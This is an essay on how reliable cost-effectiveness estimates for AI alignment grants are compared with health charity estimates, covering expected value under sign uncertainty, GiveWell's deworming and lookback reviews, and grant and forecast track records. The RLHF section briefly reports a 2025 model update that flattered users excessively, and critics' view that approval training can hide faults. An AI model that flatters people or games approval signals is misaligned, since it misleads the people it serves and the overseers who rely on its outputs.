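Let p be the probability that a project helps and B the size of the benefit. Let q be the probability that it does harm and H the size of the harm. Its expected value is

p × B − q × H

A project that is certain to save 1,000 lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives. If it instead has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 40% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, its expected value is 600 − 400, or 200 lives, which is four fifths lower. An analyst who treats the 40% as a chance of achieving nothing gets 600 lives, three times the correct figure. Leaving out the expected harm, q × H, makes an estimate too high whenever harm is possible. Decision-makers face sign uncertainty when they don't know whether an action's total effect is positive or negative.

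Two people who argued about the OpenAI grant in 2023 disagreed about the sizes of B and H. One thought that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would easily justify speeding up AI by 0.001%. The other suspected that a speed-up of 0.1% would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was unsure. To compare these effects, we need to express both as changes in risk. The first three inputs below are invented, and the last comes from 80,000 Hours' older figures:

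- in 2017, transformative AI was 20 years away
- each year less to prepare raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point
- OpenAI does a tenth of the world's alignment work
- doubling all alignment work lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points

If OpenAI does 5% more alignment work, the world does 0.5% more, which lowers the risk by about 0.0007 percentage points. Losing about six hours of preparation would raise the risk by the same amount. A 0.001% speed-up over 20 years would remove less than two hours of preparation, so the first commenter would be right that the trade was good. A 0.1% speed-up would remove about a week and do 28 times as much harm as good.

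If the grant caused 1% of the acceleration its supporter attributed to people from effective altruism, it brought AI forward by 2 to 11 days. With the inputs above, this would make the grant harmful, unless those people's safety work or Karnofsky's influence achieved much more than a 5% increase in OpenAI's alignment work. The supporter believed they did, and called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made. We can't settle the disagreement from the historical record, because no one can measure whether a grant changed the arrival of a future technology by six hours or six days.

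The number of competitors also affects the size of the harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly because many others want to race. That was less true in 2017, when Open Philanthropy could name only two leading organisations of the kind it wanted to influence. Karnofsky also has a personal interest in this argument, because he now works at Anthropic and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and co-founder. He told listeners to take his financial stake into account.

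### How close the odds are to even

In the same interview, Karnofsky suggested that nearly any work on AI might do harm. Alignment researchers could draw people to a method that fails and away from one that would have worked. They could convince companies that the problem is closer to being solved than it is, or make it easier for a small group to use obedient AI to seize power. He had also become less positive about unusual governance structures for AI companies, because they can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash.

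Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, thought that some alignment and security work would look good in 20 to 50 years with odds of about 60 to 40, if it made any difference at all. Karnofsky considered this reasonable for limited goals. For effects on the whole future of humanity, he thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49. The table applies such odds to the $87 a life that follows from 80,000 Hours' older figures, if $87 assumes that the work certainly helps and any harm would be as large as the benefit:

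| Chance of benefit / harm | Share of the value left | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 100% | $87 |
| 60% / 40% | 20% | $435 |
| 55% / 45% | 10% | $870 |
| 51% / 49% | 2% | $4,350 |
| 50.1% / 49.9% | 0.2% | $43,500 |

At 51 to 49, the advantage over GiveWell's charities almost disappears. The correction would subtract the harm twice if 80,000 Hours had already accounted for it when estimating that doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk.

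A project that is about as likely to do harm as good can still be worthwhile, because the sizes of the benefits and harms matter too. Suppose that a project directly saves 1,000 lives but also has unpredictable side effects, which follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50,000 lives. The chance that the total effect is positive is only about 51%, but the expected value is still 1,000 lives because the side effects cancel out on average. The direct estimate is too high only if the side effects are harmful on average. To lower the estimate, a donor therefore needs a reason to expect harm, such as faster AI development, and an estimate of its size.

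Karnofsky said that someone who judged malaria nets by their effects on all future generations would also put the odds that they do more good than harm close to even. A donor who corrects AI work for its distant side effects should therefore do the same for nets. It would also be inconsistent to credit AI safety with saving trillions of future people while counting only the harm it might do in the next few decades.

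Learning in advance whether a project will do good or harm can be worth more than the project itself. Suppose the chance of benefit is 51%, the chance of harm is 49%, and the two would be equally large. Carrying out the project without knowing which will happen is worth 2% of the full benefit in expectation. A donor who could find out first, and cancel the project if it would do harm, would get 51%, or about 25 times as much. No study could reveal so much about a grant like the one to OpenAI, but even a modest chance of detecting harm early could be valuable if the funder can still change course.

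### An alignment method that made chatbots useful

Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI, helped develop a technique that raises the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from an AI model. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down.

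The technique also made language models much easier to sell. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money and competition into AI.

Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay, arguing that researchers need to get basic methods working before they can study harder alignment problems. He also thought that holding the technique back would have gained little time, because people would have gone on underestimating AI and progress would have been more sudden once they realised what it could do. Critics answered that ChatGPT had started a race, and that training a model to please people can hide its faults without removing them.

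Later events support parts of the critics' case. Investment grew enormously after 2023, though larger models and better hardware also contributed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' ratings. The failure was minor and OpenAI noticed it quickly, but it shows that a model can learn to win approval in ways its developers don't want.

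Neither side can show what would have happened without the alignment researchers. If a company would have developed the technique a year later anyway, the researchers brought forward by a year both its commercial use and the safety research that builds on it. This reduces both the harm and the benefit attributable to their work, but isn't enough to determine which is larger. Defenders who discount the harm because the race would have happened anyway should apply the same discount to the safety research.

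### When donors fear making things worse

The research organisation Rethink Priorities asks users of its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model to consider the chance of harm. The model includes placeholder values for a large project to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. One user thought the exact results meant little, but reported that nearly all the estimates that allowed for risk aversion were negative.

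An invented example shows how this can happen. A donor has $1 billion and can save 200,000 lives almost for certain through health charities at $5,000 each. The alternative is an AI project with a 2% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, a 1% chance of raising it by 1 point, and a 97% chance of doing nothing. One percentage point is worth 80 million lives, so the AI project saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The table shows how different attitudes to risk change its value:

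| Attitude to risk | Value of the AI project, in lives | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 800,000 | AI |
| Count harm done by the project twice | 0 | Health |
| Count harm done by the project three times | −800,000 | Health |
| Ignore outcomes with a probability below 5% | 0 | Health |
| Ignore outcomes with a probability below 1.5% | 1,600,000 | AI |
| Count deaths from extinction three times | 2,400,000 | AI |

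The project's value becomes negative once the donor weights harm by more than (p × B)/(q × H), which is 2 in this example. Health charities become the better option at a weight of only 1.75. Moderate aversion to causing harm can therefore easily produce a negative value, even for a project that is twice as likely to help as to harm. A negative value doesn't mean the project is more likely to hurt people than to help them.

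Other kinds of caution favour the AI project. Someone who especially wants to avoid extinction should support it, because it lowers the total chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Ignoring small probabilities can also favour it, if the threshold removes the harm and keeps the benefit. Risk aversion therefore makes AI work look bad mainly to people who are averse to their own money making things worse. That attitude is understandable in a donor, but the people at risk have reason to care only about their total chance of dying, whoever causes it.

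## Health charity estimates that were checked later

Nobody yet knows how far off the alignment estimates are. Estimates in global health are easier to check after somebody has acted on them, because researchers can count vaccinated children, test drinking water for chlorine and run trials. One of the most widely cited of these estimates turned out to be about 100 times too optimistic.

### A hundredfold error in a spreadsheet

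The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies, compared how much many health programmes cost per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost. The book estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted, making it the second most cost-effective programme listed. An article in *The Lancet* and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the book's deworming figures.

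In 2011, after months of correspondence with six scholars, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the number. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* lists five mistakes. Nearly all the benefit came from curing one symptom, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm, and three of the mistakes inflated it:

- The source table counted children at risk of the impairment. The spreadsheet treated all of them as having it, although only 5% did, which overstated the number of cases 20-fold.
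- The spreadsheet took the number of cases expected among a million children and applied it to a group of 208,530, which overstated the cases by nearly another factor of five.
- Official disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The published list had swapped two of them, so the impairment got 0.463, not far below blindness at 0.6. The correct weight was 0.024, the same as for anaemia.

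The other two mistakes concerned whipworm. The spreadsheet swapped the weights of two symptoms and listed one of them as lasting 0.05 years, when the source gave 12 months. The wrong duration made treatment look worse than it was. Correcting all five mistakes raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY, 96 times the published figure.

The problem could have been found with one multiplication. If 22% of the 110 million children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America had an impairment with a weight of 0.463, the group would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official total for roundworm in that group was 31,000 DALYs.

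GiveWell thought the corrected cost estimate was too high, partly because the calculation ignored long-term effects. Its best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, about 9 to 23 times the published figure. GiveWell's first message to the spreadsheet's author missed one of the five errors and contained new ones.

Nick Beckstead warned against distrusting the whole book because of one bad estimate. GiveWell replied that the book had also misprinted the cost of treating schistosomiasis, another worm disease, as $3.36–$6.92 instead of $336–$692. It added that an estimate near the top of a ranking is especially likely to contain a large error, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. William MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, pointed out that GiveWell had looked for reasons to doubt a promising figure. If the book's errors were random, some programmes would look worse than they were,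 and people have little reason to check a programme that looks bad.

### VillageReach and the missing comparison

GiveWell's top-rated charity in 2009 was VillageReach, which improves the delivery of medical supplies to rural clinics in Africa. GiveWell expected it to save lives for under $1,000 each, on assumptions it called conservative. The evidence came from a pilot project in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province, where vaccination rates rose between 2002 and 2007. GiveWell credited VillageReach with the increase mainly because clinics ran out of vaccines less often and because VillageReach reported that other charities had done little immunisation work there. Donors gave VillageReach over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation, according to GiveWell (2013).

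GiveWell later asked for the raw data. Many clinics had not reported whether they had run out of vaccines, and GiveWell (2012) thought the missing reports were more likely to make the project look too good than too bad. Its re-analysis also found that changes in vaccination in Cabo Delgado and Niassa, the comparison province, were more alike than the original charts suggested, though both provinces differed from the rest of Mozambique. A new survey by VillageReach raised further questions about the pilot.

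None of this gives a new cost per life saved, because that cost depends on how much of the increase VillageReach caused. If three quarters of it would have happened anyway, for example, a cost of $1,000 per life becomes $4,000. Conservative assumptions about the other inputs give little protection against overestimating VillageReach's effect. They also give little protection in alignment estimates that assume a low risk or a small population but guess what the research will achieve.

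GiveWell removed VillageReach's top rating in late 2011, before the review, because the project could use little additional funding.

### Why GiveWell keeps 13% of a trial result

Deworming children might also raise their incomes as adults. A randomised trial in Kenya followed children for about 20 years after treatment, and its pooled results suggest that deworming raised their incomes by about 11%. GiveWell counts an increase of only about 1.4%, because it multiplies the effect by a "replicability adjustment" of 0.13. This is its best guess at the share of the effect that a perfect repetition of the trial would find.

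In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen describes three approaches behind the figure: an analysis of how deworming could raise income, an informal Bayesian update from a sceptical prior, and a qualitative judgement. A 2018 staff paper, *Deworming replicability adjustment*, illustrates the first approach by examining how deworming could raise income through weight gain, better cognition and more schooling.

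For cognition, the paper combines studies of deworming and test scores with estimates of how intelligence affects earnings. These imply an effect on income between −3.5% and 3.7%, with 90% confidence. The trial result, which GiveWell then put at 14.3%, had a 90% range of 4.5% to 23%. The weighted average that Karnofsky used for charities gives the trial about an eighth of the weight, because the trial's range is much wider. The corrected effect is about 2%, or 14% of the trial result. The same method gives 16% of the trial result for schooling and 4% for weight gain.

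The paper uses the 16% estimate, on the grounds that only one mechanism has to work. But taking the highest of three rough estimates is likely to overstate the effect, for the same reason that a top-ranked charity tends to do less good than estimated. However, deworming could work through more than one mechanism, and the gains might add up.

GiveWell's later adjustment factor of 13% depends on a prior of about 1%. The trial found an increase of 11%, and GiveWell raised its estimate from 1% to only 1.4%, which gives the trial a weight of about 4%. The factor (1.4% divided by 11%) is therefore specific to this trial and this prior. If the trial had found an increase of 2%, GiveWell would have had no reason to cut it to 0.26%. For the same reason, a donor can't correct an alignment estimate by multiplying it by 13%.

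Outside critics then found that the adjustment had missed a decline in the measured effect on earnings from one survey to the next. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* argued that allowing for the decline would cut the economic benefit by 60%, but GiveWell cut it by 10%. GiveWell's correction is smaller because it shrinks each survey's result towards a constant 1% before fitting a trend, which leaves effects of 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3% after 10, 15 and 20 years. It also gives only 50% weight to the view that the decline is real, a weight that Cohen acknowledges is highly subjective.

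### Published trials and the full record

GiveWell had to judge how far to trust one trial. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos measured how far published results on nudges differ from a complete record. Nudges are small changes, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, meant to influence people's behaviour. Two large "nudge units" in the United States, which test nudges with government agencies, gave them all 126 randomised trials they had conducted, covering 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos compared these with nudge trials that two earlier reviews had collected from academic journals.

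| Sample | Average increase in the desired behaviour | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units, all trials | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

The nudges worked in both samples, but the average effect was six times as large in the journal sample. The two samples covered different topics and methods, so DellaVigna and Linos built a statistical model to separate the causes of the gap. They attributed about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by the small number of participants in the academic trials. Differences between the nudges explained most of the rest.

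Publishing only significant results inflates the estimates from small trials more than those from large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that every nudge really adds 1.4 points and that journals publish only positive, statistically significant results. A small trial with a standard error of 3 points will be published only if its estimate is at least 5.9 points, so the published estimates will average about 7. If the trials are large enough to have a standard error of 0.3 points, almost all of them will be published and the average will stay at 1.4.

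The sixfold gap is not a guide to how much to discount the alumni surveys of AI safety programmes, because those surveys involve a different kind of selection. The study's method would also work for AI safety, though, if a funder published the results of every grant it had made.

### Grants that GiveWell reviewed

GiveWell began publishing reviews of this kind in 2025. It calls them lookbacks, and compares what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers the first two, and GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* summarises four reviews. The table shows how six grants turned out:

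| Grant | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, payments for vaccinating children in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers in Africa | about half of people use them | about a third as many users |
| Against Malaria Foundation, bednets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | child deaths fall by about 25% | about the same |
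| Evidence Action, iron supplements in India | 12 times GiveWell's benchmark | 8 times |
| Fortify Health, iron in flour in India | GiveWell's original projection | about twice as cost-effective |

New Incentives did better mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. Helen Keller Intl did worse because fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and more of them would have received it anyway. GiveWell originally estimated that Helen Keller's programme was more cost-effective, at $2,500 per death averted compared with about $4,000 for New Incentives. The later estimates reversed that order, with Helen Keller at about $12,200 and New Incentives at about $2,200.

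The errors went in both directions, and the largest was about fivefold. Six grants are too few to show how often GiveWell is wrong, and it chose the first two partly because they were large or important. The later figures are also estimates. In the vaccination review, GiveWell checked costs and enrolment but did not run a new trial to test whether fewer children died. It corrected that review within two weeks of publication because it had underestimated the deaths averted by about half. The bednet review went further by comparing the survival of children born just before and just after the nets arrived in their province.

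The dispenser error came from relying on the charity's own monitoring. A separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in people's water, and GiveWell and Evidence Action then arranged independent surveys. Julie Faller of GiveWell, speaking in its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), blamed three or four biases that multiplied together, including how staff chose households and how they read the chlorine tests. GiveWell decided not to renew its funding.

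### Good forecasts of the wrong thing

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) examined 198 resolved predictions out of the 660 that GiveWell made about its grants between 2021 and 2023. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated. Events that GiveWell gave an average chance of 17% happened 25% of the time, while events it considered likely happened slightly less often than it expected. GiveWell also often underestimated how long things would take.

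Correct forecasts of a grant's milestones don't guarantee a correct estimate of its impact. GiveWell made five forecasts about the iron grant in India, and all five came true, including a rise of more than 12 percentage points in the share of children receiving supplements. But the grant paid Evidence Action to advise a government that was already running the programme. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), official data show coverage rising about as fast in states that got no help. GiveWell distrusts those data, and Evidence Action had chosen states with high anaemia rates, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advice worked.

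GiveWell estimated a grant at 8 times its benchmark, with a range of 2 to 16 times meant to cover only the middle half of the possibilities. Other GiveWell researchers, using partly different assumptions, estimated 19 times for the same grant.

Alignment funders face the same problem when they forecast that a company will adopt a method they paid for. The forecast can come true even if the company would have adopted the method without the grant.

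### How much of this applies to alignment

The deworming error shows that some errors can be found without waiting for outcomes. GiveWell became suspicious when it multiplied the spreadsheet's inputs and got an impossible total. The same check works on Salamon's eight lives per dollar. At that rate, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is likely to commit in 2026 would save 8 billion people, which is everyone alive. The rate therefore can't hold at today's level of spending, whatever anyone believes about AI. Readers also found the error in the student's risk figure and the line behind the NeurIPS social by tracing inputs to their sources.

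Such checks catch inconsistencies and copying errors, but they can't replace surveys like the ones that showed how few people used the dispensers. Alignment estimates can't be checked that way, because no survey can count the catastrophes a research programme prevented.

GiveWell's researchers had trials, price lists and disease statistics, and their vitamin A estimate was still wrong by a factor of five. The deworming chapter had 18 authors, including leading experts, and its estimate was wrong by far more. Someone who guesses what share of AI risk a grant will remove has less data and gets no correction afterwards, so the typical error should be larger. This is the main reason to discount alignment estimates more heavily than health charity estimates.

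Beckstead and Buhler objected, in different forms, that health charities are the wrong reference class. Researchers have studied health programmes for decades, so a new one is unlikely to be thousands of times better than those they know. Alignment research has no such record, so shrinking an estimate of its value towards that of a typical health charity could make a correct estimate too low.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the correction. Health charities provide evidence about how large the errors in careful people's estimates are. GiveWell's staff noted that the deworming mistakes had little to do with deworming itself, and anyone who builds a long spreadsheet can confuse people at risk with people affected. That evidence applies to alignment, where errors are probably at least as large. The health cases provide much less evidence about the prior,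 meaning how good alignment projects usually are and how widely they vary.

The width of the prior can matter as much as the error in the trial. GiveWell gave the Kenyan trial a weight of 4% largely because other studies had found that deworming does little for children's weight or test scores, which made a large effect on income implausible. If its prior had been five times as wide around the same 1%, GiveWell would have given the trial a weight of about 50%, and its best guess would have been about 6% instead of 1.4%. Alignment research has few comparable studies that would make large effects implausible, so a wide prior is easier to defend there. But a wide prior also has to allow for projects that do harm, and its width doesn't justify a high average.

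Alignment research is more like the work funded by GiveWell's grants for advising governments, where the benefit depends on changing what a more powerful organisation does, than like handing out bednets. GiveWell reviewed five of these advisory programmes, which had received about $45 million. It concluded that they had broadly met their objectives and that it would fund them again, but it was highly uncertain because it couldn't tell what the governments would have done on their own.

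## AI safety grants and forecasts that were checked later

AI safety funders have published far fewer reviews of their grants than GiveWell has. One of the most systematic reviews came from an outsider, Nuño Sempere, whose *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) looked at 28 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made at least two years earlier. The fund was part of EA Funds, which collects and distributes donations. It supported many individuals and small projects, including a lot of AI safety work.

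Sempere skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of a conflict of interest. For the rest, he searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, mostly without contacting the grantees. He then judged whether each project had achieved what the fund had paid for, or something similarly valuable.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
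| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. The six that Sempere couldn't judge had received 36% of the money, more than any other group. At first he was inclined to treat them as failures, but he followed up on some and learned that a few had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. If all six succeeded, the success rate would be 74%.

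Later that year, Sempere (2021) reported in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that his review contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones. If each significant mistake misclassified one grant, the true value of the 48% figure could be anywhere from 39% to 57%. He kept most of his verdicts private, partly because a wrong one could do a grantee disproportionate harm.

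### Successful projects and lower risk

Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that the most important effects would probably be any researchers, donors or broader social change the videos produced, which were still uncertain and hard to measure.

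AI Safety Camp's assessment implied a cost of about $30,000 for each new researcher. If new researchers are the only benefit, Miles's videos, at 7 cents a view, match the camp when one view in 430,000 brings somebody into the field. If it takes 4.3 million views, the videos cost ten times as much per researcher, but the viewing figures are the same.

The other example was a $50,000 grant to a centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The organiser said the grant kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. The centre had survived as planned, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. But Sempere thought the case for the centre's impact was about the same as three years before, as there was little new evidence that it did any good.

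Counting successes also ignores their size. Suppose two funds make 20 grants each. In the first, 12 grants succeed and do one unit of good each. In the second, only two succeed, but they do 50 units each. The first fund has a success rate of 60% and the second 10%, yet the second does about eight times as much good. A reader of Sempere's review pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the fund's impact without the table showing it.

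This makes it hard to tell what a good success rate would be. Sempere, who put the rate at 30–40% (lower than his table suggests), found it disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. Another reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Sempere replied that a low success rate is encouraging only if projects either succeed hugely or fail, and modest successes are worth little. He thought most organisations had a wide range of possible results, so repeated failure should still count against them.

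The categories also don't include harm. Open Philanthropy got the board seat it wanted from its 2017 grant to OpenAI, but people still disagree about whether the grant made a catastrophe more likely.

### Why funders publish so few reviews

Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, criticised the Long-Term Future Fund for giving a small company $100,000 in 2022 to make a video game. The game was supposed to explain the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no sign of the game and argued that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

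Oliver Habryka, the application's main evaluator, accepted that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it today. He said the fund had approved it when money was abundant and good projects were scarce, and that most early-stage ventures produce nothing. He also begged donors not to expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's from anyone who funds work on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist".

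Habryka nevertheless expected donations to this kind of work to do several orders of magnitude more good than donations to global health. He could be right, but no record of past grants supports such a large advantage. His estimate, like those of Salamon and of Greaves and MacAskill, depends on the size of the stakes and on a guess about what the grants achieve.

Even a game that reaches its audience is hard to evaluate. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into safety research because of it. Another had met several people who had learned safety ideas from it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. A survey could find more people who learned from the game, but respondents would still have to guess what they would have done without it.

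One of the fund's managers agreed that it should publish more reviews of its grants. The fund had commissioned some, but was unhappy with the results. Its grantees sent progress reports every six months, which the fund used when they reapplied.

Cost is part of the problem. The fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million. A commenter suggested that spending 2–8% of the budget on evaluation would be reasonable. At 3%, the fund could spend $1,200 on checking an average grant, which pays for a few days of work at most. But if it made 200 grants of that size, it could use the same 3% to review only 20 of them, at $12,000 each. Choosing those 20 at random would prevent critics from picking only the silliest projects and the fund from picking only its successes.

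A random sample could still miss the grants that matter most. If two of the 200 had done most of the good, a sample of 20 would have an 81% chance of missing both. So the fund would also need to investigate the grants it believed were its greatest successes, and report those results separately.

Another approach is to evaluate how a funder makes decisions. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) does this for Longview, which advises wealthy donors and runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. Townsend wrote the report for Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate to effective charities. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each funder it evaluated and could see only some of Longview's past grants. It also disclosed a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund.

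Townsend concluded that Longview had a solid process and that its grants were plausibly highly cost-effective. He found no clear reason to prefer either Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, so Giving What We Can planned to split its own fund's money equally between them. He also noted that experts often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad, and that it is hard to trace what any project has achieved. Good reasoning should lead to better grants, but Townsend had little evidence about results to test whether it does.

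Longview now also has a 2025 annual report, which its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* recommends to donors as a guide to Longview's worldview and the kinds of grants it makes.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers says that many other funders now make similar grants, and that there is great interest in how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which is meant to be fast and "tolerant of failure". Tolerating failure is sensible if the successes are valuable enough to make up for the failures, but donors can't judge that without reviews of both. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a donor says they don't give to such projects partly because no independent evaluator exists. A guest manager of the old fund wrote that they would love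 to pay for an evaluator if somebody could do the job well.

### How well grantmakers predict results

Open Philanthropy has been better at checking its forecasts than at publishing what its grants achieved. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 of these predictions across all of Open Philanthropy's causes and had scored 743 as true or false.

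| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, apart from the eight forecasts above 90%. Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

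The score has three components:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of forecast events that happened, which was 51%, so the last term is 0.250. Resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, was 0.037 out of a maximum of about 0.25. Miscalibration must therefore have been only about 0.004. Staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but had limited ability to predict which goals a grantee would reach. Events they gave a 50–60% chance happened 64% of the time, and those they gave a 70–80% chance happened 69% of the time. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought one reason might be that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

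A commenter noticed that the errors at both ends of the table suggested overconfidence. Open Philanthropy responded by fitting a straight line to the ten groups. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and the 95% confidence interval for the actual slope was 0.77 to 1.00. The middle of that interval, 0.88, implies a small correction based on Open Philanthropy's own results. It would shrink each forecast about an eighth of the way towards 50%, so 90% would become about 85%.

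Open Philanthropy's staff were too hopeful about the successes they considered most likely and too pessimistic about the least likely ones. This is overconfidence, but the scored forecasts show little or no optimism about grantees overall. Staff expected about 50% of the events to happen if we take the middle of each probability range, or about 55% if we take the top, where round numbers such as 60% and 70% fall, and 51% happened. This comparison is only a rough test of optimism. Only 2% of the forecasts were about something bad happening, which Open Philanthropy considered too few for a conclusive test.

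The record may look better than it should, because the person who made a forecast usually also scored it. A further 487 forecasts were due but unscored, mainly because the grants were still active and might be renewed. If only 40% of those come true, the overall rate will fall from 51% to 47%, and staff will look somewhat more optimistic. But a forecast with a deadline counts as false even if the grantee succeeds a month late, which makes the record look worse.

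Staff also chose their own questions, and may have chosen easy or unimportant ones. This could explain why their longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as their short-range ones. A commenter suggested having someone else read the case for a grant and choose the questions that matter to the decision. Open Philanthropy was trying this, but said it would be hard to do on a large scale because outsiders lack context, grantmakers have little time, and much of the information is confidential.

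In an internal document that Prieto quotes, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy might never know whether a grant caused a grantee's success, but could at least check whether the success happened. An alignment funder can therefore use its record of past forecasts to lower the estimated chance that a team will publish a method from, say, 90% to 85%, but it has no comparable record for correcting a guess that the method will remove 1% of the danger.

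### Forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasts about the distant future are harder to score than forecasts about grants. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts of events at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge right or wrong.

Some forecasts about AI were precise enough to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) estimated long-term risks and answered questions about the next few years. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. On four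 questions about AI's performance, including that one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of about 10%, and experts gave about 25%.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The tournament therefore hasn't settled their larger disagreement, over the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38% and the median expert at 3%. In 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert on a later panel was probably still underestimating AI progress.

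Other forecasters have also moved to earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), reports that since 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, has fallen from 50 years until artificial general intelligence to five. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. These changes are weaker evidence than the Olympiad result, because a revised forecast can still be wrong. Some early predictions also expected events too soon, such as Yudkowsky's prediction of a nanotechnology war by 2015.

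If powerful AI is closer than most forecasters thought, older estimates may have understated the importance of AI risk, but they could still have overstated what each dollar achieves. The invented programme from the start assumed a 25% chance that dangerous AI arrives in the period considered, and saved a life for $250. If that chance should have been 75%, the estimated number of lives saved triples. If the programme supplies 0.1% of the necessary research instead of 1%, the number falls to a tenth. With both corrections, saving a life costs about $830.

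Faster progress can also make a programme less valuable. If AI arrives in five years, a course for teenagers who will start their research in eight years comes too late to affect it. So a donor who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected should rate the problem as more important, but may have to lower the estimated value of slow projects. The donor has to judge separately how much the danger rises, since doing well at mathematics doesn't make a system hard to control.

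### Early attention to AI risk

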